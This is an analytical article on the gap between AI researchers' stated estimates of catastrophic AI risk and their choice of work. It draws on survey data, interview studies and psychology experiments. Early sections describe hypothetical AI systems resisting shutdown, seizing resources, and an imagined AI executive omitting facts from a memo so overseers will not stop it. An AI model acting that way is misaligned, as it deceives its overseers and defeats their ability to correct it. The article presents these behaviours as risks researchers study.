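# Why experts accept AI risk arguments in the abstract yet fail to act on them

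## What AI researchers say about the risk and what they do

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of this risk was about 5%, and most wanted more research on making AI safe, but few seem to change what they work on. The belief-action gap is the difference between the risk a researcher professes and what the researcher does about it. The gap seems to exist at AI companies as well as universities. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 opens Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

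### The argument and its timing

The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, presented respondents with the argument for this risk in the words of the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Engineers give a system an objective, a quantity to maximise, but human values are very hard to specify, so the objective will probably leave some of them out. If it depends on only some of the things that can vary in the world, a system that optimises hard will often push the others to extreme values, since doing so may increase the objective slightly. People may care a great deal about one of those other things, so in Russell's words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Russell adds that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and to acquire physical and computational resources. This requires only a task, not a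 survival instinct, because a system can't complete a task once somebody has switched it off. Together, these points describe a powerful system that pursues a slightly wrong goal and has reason to resist correction.

A researcher's timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level. In these surveys, that level is usually high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues pooled 1,714 answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and got a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The researchers answered in October 2023, before three years of fast progress.

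### The survey of AI authors

The same survey is the best-documented evidence of the gap. Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. The team offered $50 for about 15 minutes, and the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to give people with strong views about extinction little reason to opt in or out. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so the number of answers varies between results.

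With a response rate of 15%, the people who answered may not be representative. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, points out that such rates are normal for very large mailings. Stronger evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines. Their median for human extinction or a similar loss of control was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey to push the number up. Some bias may still come from people who chose not to respond. Grace knows of a few researchers who stayed away because of their opinions, but thinks they are too few to matter.

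Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. None seem to have appeared by December 2026, so the 2023 figures are the newest in the series.

In the main question on risk, the team asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Of the respondents, 58% gave it at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same paper, also reports that one in ten gave it at least 25%. Several differently worded questions that asked directly about extinction produced medians of 5% or 10%. Most respondents (68%) thought good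 outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that 68% still gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

Of 1,329 respondents, 70% also said society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does at present (36% said "more" and 34% "much more"), while only 8% wanted less. The wording makes this support weaker than it looks. The question defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, with examples ranging from work on extinction risk to making models easier to interpret, so a researcher who cares only about reliable medical software could honestly answer "much more". It also asked about society's priorities, so respondents could want more safety research without intending to do any themselves.

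The answers about Russell's argument show the sharpest contrast between how important researchers consider the problem and how much they value working on it now. Of 1,322 respondents, 54% said that the argument points at a very important problem, including 13% who put it among the most important in the field. Another 32% called it moderately important and 14% dismissed it. Most also thought it harder than other problems in AI. But Grace and colleagues report that respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on this problem today than on other problems in AI. According to AI Impacts, 31% considered it more valuable (9% much more), 39% as valuable, and 30% less valuable (8% much less).

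Those group totals set a minimum for the share of respondents who held both views. If 54% thought the problem at least very important, and 69% thought work on it no more valuable than other work, then at least 23% must have thought both. The true share could be anywhere from 23% to 54%.

Those people are not necessarily inconsistent. Somebody who expects HLMI in the 2040s may think the problem is important and hard but too early to work on. Similarly, an engineer in 1900 could have foreseen that crowded skies would one day need traffic control and still have been right to work on wings. The value of working on a problem today depends not only on its importance but also on whether there is anything useful to do yet and how many others are already doing it.

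Respondents in 2023 were split on the pace of AI. When asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. Opinion may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development, but the questions differ too much for the two results to show a trend. A researcher can also favour a slowdown while helping to train the next model.

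### The Gates interviews

Vael Gates tested on a small scale whether arguments about AI risk change researchers' work, by presenting the arguments in interviews and following up later. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers. Of these, 92 were chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences, and five were recommended. Their median age was about 30, and PhD students were the largest group. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend.

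Gates presented the argument in two parts, both about an imaginary AI chief executive. In the first, the owners tell the AI to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, but researchers find it hard to translate such wishes into mathematics that a system can optimise. Gates then asked what the interviewee thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. In the second part, the AI finds that its plans fail whenever people shut it down. It needs their approval of a one-page memo, so it leaves things out. The claim here was that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid shutdown and other limits, and that this is also dangerous.

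Fifty-five of the 97 called the first claim valid at some point in the conversation, and 55 said the same of the second. These are generous counts of acceptance because they include people who also expressed doubts before or after. People who resisted the claims said that normal development would solve the problem, that testing would catch it before release, or that humans have alignment problems too.

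Gates has answers from 55 people on whether they would work on AI risk. Three already did, and thirteen were interested with reservations. Nearly all of the thirteen said they would first need to learn more, or to have a more specific research question or some incentive. Accepting the argument made no visible difference. Among the 50 people with answers to both questions, 32% of those who accepted the first claim were interested or already at work, compared with 31% of those who did not. The 31% probably overstates interest among sceptics, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, and the sceptics who were asked were likely the more sympathetic ones.

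Researchers who expected advanced AI later were less interested in working on alignment, and those already working on it all seem to have expected advanced AI within 50 years. This could be because nearer problems motivate people more, because people sensibly leave distant problems for later, or because those who go into alignment come to hold shorter timelines.

The uninterested interviewees did not see the problem as theirs to address, since they had other research priorities, interests, skills and positions. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems first, and some felt too far from the forefront of such research to be a good fit. Many interviewees also assumed that somebody else, whether the leading companies, governments or society at large, was dealing with the problem or would do so in time. These reasons concern fit and priorities rather than remoteness, but a person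 unmoved by a remote danger might well give an interviewer the same reasons.

At the end of July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates's team emailed 86 of the participants, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take a new action in their work. So at least 30 people reported a lasting effect on their beliefs but no new action in their work.

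Surprisingly, none of the thirteen who had expressed interest in alignment research was among the twelve. All twelve had either said no to such work or have no answer on record. With numbers this small, this could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that stated interest predicts what people will do.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the 15% figure. The interviewees were volunteers, who may be easier to influence than colleagues who ignored the invitation. Participants decided for themselves what counted as a new action, which could be anything from reading a paper to changing fields. There was no control group, so nobody knows how many would have changed between February and July without an interview. One person did most of the transcript coding, and nobody checked all of it. A lasting effect also does not necessarily mean more worry, since people who had not accepted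 the first claim reported such an effect more often than people who had.

### Three gaps

It is easy to treat all this as evidence of one gap when there are three.

A researcher can endorse an argument without giving its conclusion any particular probability. Someone who calls an argument valid in conversation may mean only that the reasoning is coherent, and can consistently put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand. Gates recorded this kind of endorsement in the interviews. The 54% in the author survey who rated Russell's problem at least very important were also endorsing an argument, but they gave probabilities elsewhere in the questionnaire, so each person's endorsement can be compared with their estimates.

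Other researchers give a probability and are not concerned. In the author survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. False information came top, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe from a powerful AI system whose goals are not set right came seventh when the scenarios were ranked by extreme concern. On another question, 55% of 671 respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI are due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of the research. These answers suggest a community that is fairly calm about a 5% chance of disaster, but the evidence is indirect. Grace and colleagues admit that a scenario can rank high because it is likely or because it would be terrible. Respondents were also judging how much concern a scenario deserves, which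 a person can do without feeling any.

Some researchers are concerned about the risk but don't change their work. Gates's follow-up comes closest to measuring this, but it relies on participants' own reports. The author survey has only a proxy, a question about the value of working on the problem today, which measures opinions about where effort should go. Neither study tracked what researchers later published or which jobs they took. It is also unclear how much change would be enough. A field of many thousands could take a 5% risk very seriously by moving a tenth of its people to work on it, in which case most worried researchers would be right to stay where they are.

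There are four competing explanations for the remaining gaps. Construal-level theory, from psychology, holds that people think more abstractly about things that seem more distant, so a catastrophe decades away remains a general idea that doesn't suggest any particular action. Research on the affect heuristic suggests that people judge a risk by how bad it feels, so a danger they don't dread does little to motivate them, whatever probability they assign to it. A more sceptical explanation is that researchers gave a number only because somebody asked, and never held it as a working belief. Finally, researchers may believe what they say but stay in their current work because they have sound reasons to think that switching would achieve little, or because of financial and career pressures.

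## The view that a distant danger is thought about too abstractly

Construal-level theory can explain the belief-action gap only if psychological distance makes people think more abstractly and abstract thinking changes their judgments and choices. Psychologists have tested the first condition in more than a hundred experiments. The results of the largest, published in 2026, counted against the theory.

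### The theory

Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope first studied distance in time. In an experiment published in 1998, they asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday activities either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, participants chose between a description of the means and a description of the purpose. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". People who imagined doing the activities next year chose the purpose more often. The questionnaire, called the Behavior Identification Form, became the most common measure of abstraction in this research.

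Trope and Liberman (2003) turned the finding into a general theory in *Temporal Construal*. A construal is a person's mental representation of a thing or event, and its level is how abstract it is. A high-level construal keeps the few features that give an event its meaning, while a low-level construal adds context and incidental detail. A feature belongs to the high level if changing it would make the event a different sort of event. In Trope and Liberman's example, a scientist can think of running a study as "advancing science", as testing a hypothesis, or as entering the data that came in that morning.

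People judge an event as they represent it, so the value they place on a distant event should depend mainly on its abstract features. "Helping another person" sounds good, but "giving a dollar to a homeless person on the New York subway late at night" may sound less so, and Trope and Liberman therefore predict that the same act will attract people more when it is far off. More generally, distance should increase the weight people give to why they would do something (its desirability) and reduce the weight they give to how they would do it (its feasibility).

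Trope and Liberman think the pattern starts as a sensible habit. People usually learn the details of an event only as it approaches, and can often put off deciding until then, so they start from general knowledge and goals. They think the habit then spreads to cases where it no longer makes sense, so that people think more abstractly about a distant event even when they know just as much about it as about a near one. Abstract thinking may also be useful because it applies to more situations. Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, point out that a request to play some music works almost anywhere, unlike a request to play a CD, which only works where people have CDs.

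*Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) describes four ways something can be distant from oneself, here and now: in time, in space, socially, and in hypotheticality (how unlikely or unreal it seems). To the typical respondent in the 2023 survey of AI authors, an AI catastrophe was distant in time and likelihood, but not in space or socially, since human extinction would include the respondents.

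Early experiments seemed to find the effect consistently. Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup (2023), in *Association between abstraction level and time*, describe one in which people sorted camping equipment into fewer, broader groups when the trip was a year away than when it was next weekend. Soderberg and colleagues describe another, in which New York University students watched a video and wrote about it in more abstract language if they thought it came from Florence instead of Manhattan.

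### Near and far modes

The economist Robin Hanson brought the theory into debates about the long-term future in posts on the blog Overcoming Bias from 2008 onwards. He calls the two ways of thinking "near" and "far" modes. In near mode, people attend to details, exceptions and practical obstacles. In far mode, they think in broad categories and ideals, and place too much confidence in simple theories. The long-term future is remote and hypothetical, so people think about it almost entirely in far mode.

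Hanson also added an evolutionary speculation that is not part of Trope and Liberman's theory. He suggested that near mode has to produce good decisions because mistakes about near things are harmful. Opinions about far things have few practical consequences and mostly affect how other people see us, so far mode can serve to make a good impression. On this view, someone can hold admirable opinions about the fate of humanity that have almost no connection to what they do at work. Evidence that distance makes people think abstractly would not show that abstract thinking evolved to impress others.

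The best case for applying these ideas to AI researchers depends on distinguishing the distant danger from the immediate decision about what to work on. A doctoral student might hear Russell's argument and expect HLMI in the 2040s. Working on the problem would mean helping humanity survive, which is extremely desirable. But starting this term would mean reading an unfamiliar literature, disappointing a supervisor who works on something else and abandoning a half-finished paper. According to the theory, practical details like these dominate decisions about the near future. The student can therefore sincerely agree that the problem is among the most important in the field and still decide not to work on it this term.

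The student might also keep postponing it. In *The effect of level of construal on the temporal distance of activity*, Liberman, Trope and colleagues (2007) found in four studies that thinking about why one would do something, rather than how, makes a later date seem right for doing it. If people mostly understand an activity through its purpose, they would feel that it can be done later, and they would still feel that way a year on.

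This view fits Vael Gates's interviews, in which interested researchers mostly felt they lacked knowledge, a specific question or an incentive. They had accepted the reasons for working on the problem, and their reservations were about how to do it. The view also fits the author survey, in which far more respondents called the problem very important than thought it especially valuable to work on today. But people who had thought about the problem in detail and found real obstacles could give the same answers, so this evidence is only suggestive.

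Research within the theory's own literature complicates this explanation. *Transcending Temptation Through Abstraction* reviews evidence that how people construe a situation affects whether they stick to distant goals when something more immediate tempts them, and proposes that abstract thinking helps. If so, a researcher who thinks abstractly should find it easier to give up a comfortable project for the sake of the long-term future. A defender of the explanation could answer that abstraction helps only when people apply it to the present choice, by asking what today's work is ultimately for. The student in the example thinks abstractly about the danger but concretely about the term ahead. This answer is coherent, but it lets the theory explain both researchers who act and those who don't, unless somebody measures how each of them thinks about the choice.

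### How discounting differs

Discounting means giving an outcome less weight the later it comes, and it can explain the same behaviour without any change in how people think about the danger. In a common formula, an outcome that would be worth *A* if it came at once is worth

V = A / (1 + kD)

when it is *D* years away, where *k* measures how steeply the person discounts. Suppose that a researcher could do some useful safety work. The researcher would value its benefit at 3 if it came immediately, and the cost, in lost progress on other projects, is 1 and falls due now. Let *k* be 0.1 a year. If the danger is 40 years away, the benefit is worth 3 / (1 + 4) = 0.6 today. That is less than the cost, so the researcher carries on as before. If the danger is 4 years away, the benefit is worth 3 / 1.4, or about 2.1, and the researcher switches. The break-even point is 20 years.

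In this example, the researcher thinks catastrophe is equally likely and equally bad in both cases. The danger is no more vivid or detailed at 4 years than at 40, so the delay alone changes the decision. Gates's finding that researchers with shorter timelines are more willing to work on AI risk is therefore not in itself evidence for construal-level theory.

The formula can also reproduce the postponement. Suppose somebody asks the same researcher, with the danger still 40 years away, to commit to starting in ten years. The cost, at a delay of ten years, counts for only 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, which is less than the benefit's 0.6, so the researcher agrees. Ten years later, the cost is due at once and counts for 1 again, while the benefit, still 30 years away, is worth only 0.75, so the researcher backs out.

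The two theories do disagree about how delay affects an outcome's value. In the discounting formula, every outcome loses value with delay. Trope and Liberman predict that distance increases the value of an event's abstract features and decreases the value of its concrete ones. This difference is hard to observe in a career decision, where a researcher weighs both kinds of feature at once. It is much easier to test whether distance makes people think about events more abstractly. If it doesn't, discounting is the simpler explanation for any effect of shorter timelines.

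### Does distance make people think more abstractly?

Psychologists usually report the size of such an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a person picked at random from the distant group will score higher than one picked from the other group half the time when d is zero, and 56% of the time when d is 0.2. Liberman and Trope's 1998 experiment had a d of 0.92, which corresponds to about 74%. With only 32 participants, the estimate was very uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the data) ran from 0.18 to 1.66.

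The later literature seemed to confirm a substantial effect. Soderberg and colleagues combined 125 studies of distance and abstraction and found an average effect of 0.475, on a scale nearly identical to d. Trope, Liberman and their current and former lab members did not get larger effects than independent researchers, and effects were similar across the four kinds of distance.

An average like this can be too high if studies that find nothing stay unpublished. Soderberg and colleagues saw signs that studies with small effects were missing. When they used a standard method to estimate the missing results and included them, the average fell to 0.299. They doubted that this figure was more accurate than the original, because the method can overcorrect when true effects differ between studies.

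Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2024 with a newer correction for publication bias and estimated a smaller effect of distance on abstraction, close to zero, according to *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025). Maier and colleagues also found far more positive results than studies of this size should have produced. However, *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on Replication Index, a blog about the credibility of psychology, argues that the correction tends to pull estimates towards zero even when an effect exists, which would make the near-zero estimate weaker evidence than it looks.

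The blog is hardly biased in the theory's favour. Ulrich Schimmack, who writes it, had examined 3,970 test results from 200 articles on construal level and concluded that the literature contained no credible evidence for the theory. In a 2022 post on Replication Index, *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*, he predicted that a large multi-lab replication then in preparation would find an effect below 0.2.

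No correction can fully recover the results of unpublished studies. New experiments avoid the problem if the researchers recruit enough people and commit to an analysis in advance. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood did this with students at the University of California, Davis, in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* The students selected the date one day or one year ahead and spent a minute imagining their lives at that time. They then completed the Behavior Identification Form, which asks people to choose between descriptions of 25 activities. The researchers excluded students who gave the wrong date or later misremembered the time frame, among others, leaving 485. The one-year group chose the abstract description for an average of 13.88 activities, compared with 12.60 for the one-day group. The standard deviation was about 4.6, so the standardized difference, d, was 0.276 (confidence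 interval 0.097 to 0.455).

This is good evidence for a small effect. Ledgerwood had also worked on the 2015 meta-analysis, and the new paper concedes that the earlier average was probably too high. Sánchez and colleagues also list previous studies that used the same questionnaire, nearly all of them small. The one large study, an unpublished experiment with 897 people, found an effect of 0.18 in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

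### The multi-lab replication

Calderon and colleagues then organised the test that Schimmack had written about. It was a registered report, in which reviewers assess the plan before data collection, and the journal version appeared in 2026. Between July 2023 and October 2024, 78 labs in 27 countries and regions collected usable data from 11,775 people, mostly young adults. Each person took part in one of four experiments, one for each kind of distance. The experiments on time and space repeated famous studies as closely as possible. The team found no suitable original studies for social distance and likelihood, so it adapted the same designs.

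| Kind of distance | What participants imagined | Original d | Multi-lab d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing things tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | Living near their own city or a distant one | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend who had a 95% or 5% chance of moving | None | 0.03 |
| Social | A similar or dissimilar person doing things | None | −0.27 |

In the experiment on time, people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09 abstract descriptions out of 19 on average, and people who imagined next year chose 9.41. The difference of 0.32 is about 0.08 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who imagined next year would have the higher score about 52% of the time. The confidence interval ran from 0.003 to 0.16 standard deviations, and its upper end was slightly below the lower end of the interval from 1998. The effects in the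 experiments on space and likelihood were indistinguishable from zero.

The effect of social distance was the opposite of what was predicted, but a fault in the questionnaire seems to be the reason. Its abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer than the concrete ones, and people describe someone similar to themselves in nicer terms. When Calderon and colleagues controlled for this, the effect vanished (d = 0.006). The same correction slightly raised the effect of time, to d = 0.12.

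A null result can also mean that the measure is too crude to detect the change. Calderon and colleagues had checked for this in advance by asking people directly to think about events in abstract or concrete terms, which produced a very large difference in their questionnaire answers (d = 1.42). None of the other four measures the team tried worked as intended. The questionnaire captures only one part of abstraction, the difference between thinking about why and thinking about how, and not, for instance, whether people sort things into broad or narrow categories. But that difference matters most for the explanation of researchers' conduct.

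Detecting an effect of 0.08 four times out of five would take 4,927 participants, but the median earlier experiment had 70. If the true effect is close to 0.08, most of those experiments had almost no chance of detecting it, and their many positive results must have come largely from luck, selective publication or flexible analysis. The theory's defenders would have to show that the true effect is much larger and that something about the replication hid it.

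### The defenders' reply

The 2026 commentary *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* argues that the project fell below the normal standards of psychological research. It points to inattentive participants, people who took the study in a language other than their own, translations that lost the intended meaning, and weak or confusing manipulations of distance.

Inattention was common. In the experiment on time, 21.5% of participants could not say afterwards when the activities they imagined were supposed to take place. When Calderon and colleagues removed these people, the estimate stayed at 0.08, although the confidence interval now just included zero. The question may have missed some inattentive participants, since a person can remember the words "next year" and still have ignored them while choosing between descriptions. But if inattention were hiding a large effect,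 removing the least attentive fifth of the sample should have revealed some of it.

Bad translations would matter most outside the English-speaking labs. Calderon and colleagues found no evidence that the effects varied by country or language, and the results differed between labs no more than chance would produce. Translation is therefore an unlikely explanation for a fall from 0.92 to 0.08, though this doesn't rule out a problem with non-native speakers, who may have been present in many of the labs.

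The complaint about manipulations is stronger. Calderon and colleagues tested their manipulations by asking people who had been in a different experiment how distant "tomorrow" or "next year" felt. The difference was large (d = 0.98), but hardly anyone doubts that next year feels further away than tomorrow. The commentary is right that this does not check whether participants felt the distance while they answered the questionnaire. However, labs in which the difference felt larger did not find larger effects on abstraction. The instructions were also nearly the same as in 1998, when they produced an effect of 0.92 in 32 people, and it is hard to see how they could have done so if they are too weak to change how people think.

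The Davis study suggests what a stronger manipulation might achieve, since its students spent a minute imagining the future and had to get the date right. Its effect is larger than the multi-lab one, though the confidence intervals overlap between about 0.10 and 0.16. An average that gives more weight to the more precise result is roughly 0.11. The commentary also reports a reanalysis of some of the multi-lab data and a new study, and both found an effect of temporal distance. These results strengthen the case that the effect exists. But Calderon and colleagues had already found a small effect of time, so the defenders need a large one, and even the carefully designed Davis study didn't find that.

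*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports similar results from 20 published studies of the theory, chosen at random and repeated with two and a half times as many participants. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average effect was below the equivalent of d = 0.2. These failures are harder to blame on one questionnaire or one set of translations.

The most favourable recent evidence comes from a different kind of experiment, in which Bausenhart and colleagues asked 96 people to sort words by pressing one of two keys. As predicted, people responded faster when words for the future shared a key with abstract nouns, such as "principle", than with concrete nouns, such as "window". However, the association was largely absent for words about the past, which is just as distant. Bausenhart and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the future plays an important role. An association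 between words also does not establish that distance changes how somebody thinks about a particular event.

### From abstraction to conduct

Calderon and colleagues tested only whether distance leads to abstraction, not whether it changes predictions, evaluations or behaviour. The explanation of researchers' conduct depends on these later effects. Soderberg and colleagues had examined 179 studies of such effects and found an average effect size of 0.526, or 0.383 after correcting for missing studies. However, this literature is similar to the one on abstraction and shows similar signs of publication bias, and at least one of the later effects has proved hard to replicate. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* reports four large studies of an earlier claim that people judge distant acts more severely or more favourably than near ones. The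 studies found no systematic effect of distance in time.

Even if the effects on behaviour are real, they are now difficult to attribute to abstraction. Suppose distance changes behaviour only by making people think more abstractly. If moving an event from tomorrow to next year raises abstraction by 0.08 standard deviations, it can change behaviour by at most about 0.08 standard deviations, and by less if anything else affects behaviour too. An effect of 0.4 or 0.5 standard deviations would need some other cause, unless the questionnaire misses most of the abstraction that matters.

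Of the 55 AI researchers who told Gates whether they would work on AI risk, 16 (29%) were interested or already doing so. If willingness depended only on how abstractly a researcher thinks about the danger, a shift of 0.08 standard deviations towards the concrete would raise that share to about 32%. The larger effect from the Davis study would raise it to about 39%. Realistic figures would be lower, because supervisors, funding and interests clearly affect willingness as well.

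These numbers hold only if the difference between tomorrow and next year is a fair guide to the difference between a catastrophe in 2047 and one in 2030, and it may not be. Soderberg and colleagues found that most experiments on time used gaps of a year or less, and that within this range, wider gaps produced larger effects. If that trend continued over decades, a large change in timelines might matter more than these experiments suggest. But the effect could just as easily level off. A danger four years away is much more distant than anything in the usual experiment, so people might think about it as abstractly as one forty years away, in which case shorter timelines would change nothing until the last year or so.

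The studies also relied on young adults choosing how to describe actions such as locking a door, which may not be a good model for a specialist thinking about the end of humanity. Experiments that present a real danger as nearer or further away are more relevant, but a change in people's answers could equally come from discounting, or from distance dulling their feelings, which is a separate explanation for inaction.

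Construal-level theory therefore gives little support to the claim that researchers fail to act because a far-off date makes them think too abstractly. It is still plausible that they think about AI catastrophe abstractly because they know so few details. In the laboratory experiments, people receive the same information about near and distant events, but in ordinary life they usually know less about distant ones. Russell's argument doesn't specify a particular system, date or sequence of events. A researcher who expected HLMI next year could find the argument just as hard to turn into a plan of work.

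If lack of detail is the obstacle, the remedy is also different. To test it, someone could give a random half of a group of researchers the concrete examples and specific research questions that some of Gates's interviewees wanted, without trying to change anyone's timelines, and then compare how much work each half did on the problem.

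## The view that judgments of danger follow feeling

Concrete detail might also influence researchers by making an AI catastrophe frightening. Psychologists use "affect" to mean the feeling that something is good or bad, from faint dislike to terror. The affect heuristic means judging how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad it feels. If AI researchers do this, those who like their field will see less danger in it. A related theory holds that feelings often move people more than estimates do, so a researcher who accepts an estimate of a danger but doesn't dread it will do little about it.

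Only the prediction about dread can explain the gap between belief and action. Liking AI would lower the probability a researcher assigns to catastrophe. That could help explain why the median in the 2023 author survey was 5% rather than 20%, but not why people who say 5% carry on with the same work.

### Judging risk and benefit by one feeling

The more beneficial people think something is, the less risky they usually judge it to be. They see vaccines and X-rays as very beneficial and fairly safe, and food additives as risky and not much use. Yet among the things people keep, actual risk and benefit should rise together, if they are related at all, because people tend to ban or abandon things that are both dangerous and useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that both judgments come from a single feeling about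 the thing. They also considered a less emotional explanation, that people weigh the risk against the benefit and report the net result whether they are asked about risk or benefit.

Finucane and colleagues put people under time pressure to separate the two explanations, since hurried people have less chance to analyse and should rely more on feeling. Fifty-four psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and alcohol. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, after which the computer beeped until they answered. For each item, the team calculated the correlation between people's risk and benefit ratings, which is −1 for a perfect inverse relation and 0 for none. It averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without. For alcohol, the figures were −0.71 and 0.07.

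This evidence is weaker than it first looks. The hurried students took only about a second less per rating (4.4 seconds against 5.5). When the team instead calculated a correlation for each student across the items, leaving out the two most extreme, the averages were −0.45 and −0.33, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

In the other experiment, a more direct test, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short passage about each, and rated them again. Each student read only that the risks were high, that the risks were low, that the benefits were high, or that the benefits were low. After reading about the good safety record of nuclear power, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage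 did not mention any benefits.

Individual students were less predictable. The passage changed its target rating in the intended direction only half the time. In the 331 cases where it did, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved the opposite way 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the Oregon experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, but did not repeat the one on time pressure. The table shows the average change in whichever rating, risk or benefit, people had read nothing about.

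| What people read | Other rating | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. The correlation between the two kinds of change was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one, compared with about −0.75 in the original. These correlations are based on 12 group averages, so they do not show that an individual's judgments are as tightly linked.

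The replication shows that information about risk changes judgments of benefit, and that good news about benefits lowers judged risk. But as Efendic and colleagues point out, neither they nor the original team showed that a change in feeling produced the effect, and people may just understand "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Some of the effect could even be sound reasoning, since someone who learns that nuclear power is safe may infer that a country can make more use of it. The failed prediction also suggests that people were thinking about what they read. Having few benefits doesn't make a technology more dangerous, and people who read that a technology had few benefits did not judge it to be riskier.

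The third row is the relevant one for AI researchers, who constantly hear about the benefits of their work. Hearing about benefits lowered judged risk by a modest 0.62 points on a ten-point scale. The author survey can't show whether the same thing happens with AI, because respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. Anyone who gave more to the good outcomes had to give less to the bad ones, whatever they felt.

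### Dread as the motive for action

In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argued that people evaluate a risk intellectually and react to it emotionally at the same time. The intellectual evaluation depends mainly on how likely and how bad the outcome is. The emotional reaction also depends on how vividly people can picture the outcome, whether they have experienced anything like it, and how soon it will come. When the two conflict, the emotional reaction often decides what people do.

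This view concerns the emotions people feel while making a decision. Earlier theories had mostly focused on the emotions people expect to feel later, such as a gambler's regret after losing. An AI researcher can correctly predict that the end of humanity would be horrifying, yet feel very little while saying so.

Loewenstein and colleagues describe a card game that seems to show what happens when people know about a risk but don't fear it. Players drew cards from four decks. Two paid $100 a card but had occasional losses so large that anyone who kept drawing from them would lose money overall. The other two paid $50 and were safer. Players with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, understood the game and badly wanted to win, but after a loss they went back to the dangerous decks sooner than healthy players did, and they often went bankrupt. They also lacked the stress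 response that healthy players showed in their skin just before drawing from a dangerous deck.

This is a small-scale example of the gap between belief and action, but the brain damage may have affected more than the patients' fear. Loewenstein and colleagues also note that the fearless players would have done best if the risky decks had paid better on average.

Feelings can also be insensitive to how likely an outcome is. In experiments, people waiting for a possible electric shock reacted more strongly, physically, when the shock would be stronger, but its probability made no difference unless it was zero. In another experiment, people would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. They would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful shock, and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. If dread of an AI catastrophe works in the same way, a researcher's estimate of its probability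 could rise from 5% to 50% without much effect on how the researcher feels.

But these results also create a difficulty for the theory. People paid seven times as much to avoid a 1% chance of a shock as to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, so one might expect even a small chance of human extinction to terrify them. Defenders could answer that it is easy to imagine a shock and hard to imagine how AI would kill everyone. That is plausible, but neither the author survey nor Vael Gates's interviews measured how vividly researchers picture AI causing extinction.

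Fear usually grows as a danger approaches, even if people's estimates of its probability and severity stay the same. In one experiment, people who expected a shock in one minute were more anxious than those who expected it in three or twelve. This could explain why, in Gates's interviews, the researchers with longer timelines were less interested in alignment work. But the experiment tested delays of minutes, and AI timelines span decades. A catastrophe in 2035 and one in 2060 may both be too remote to frighten anybody.

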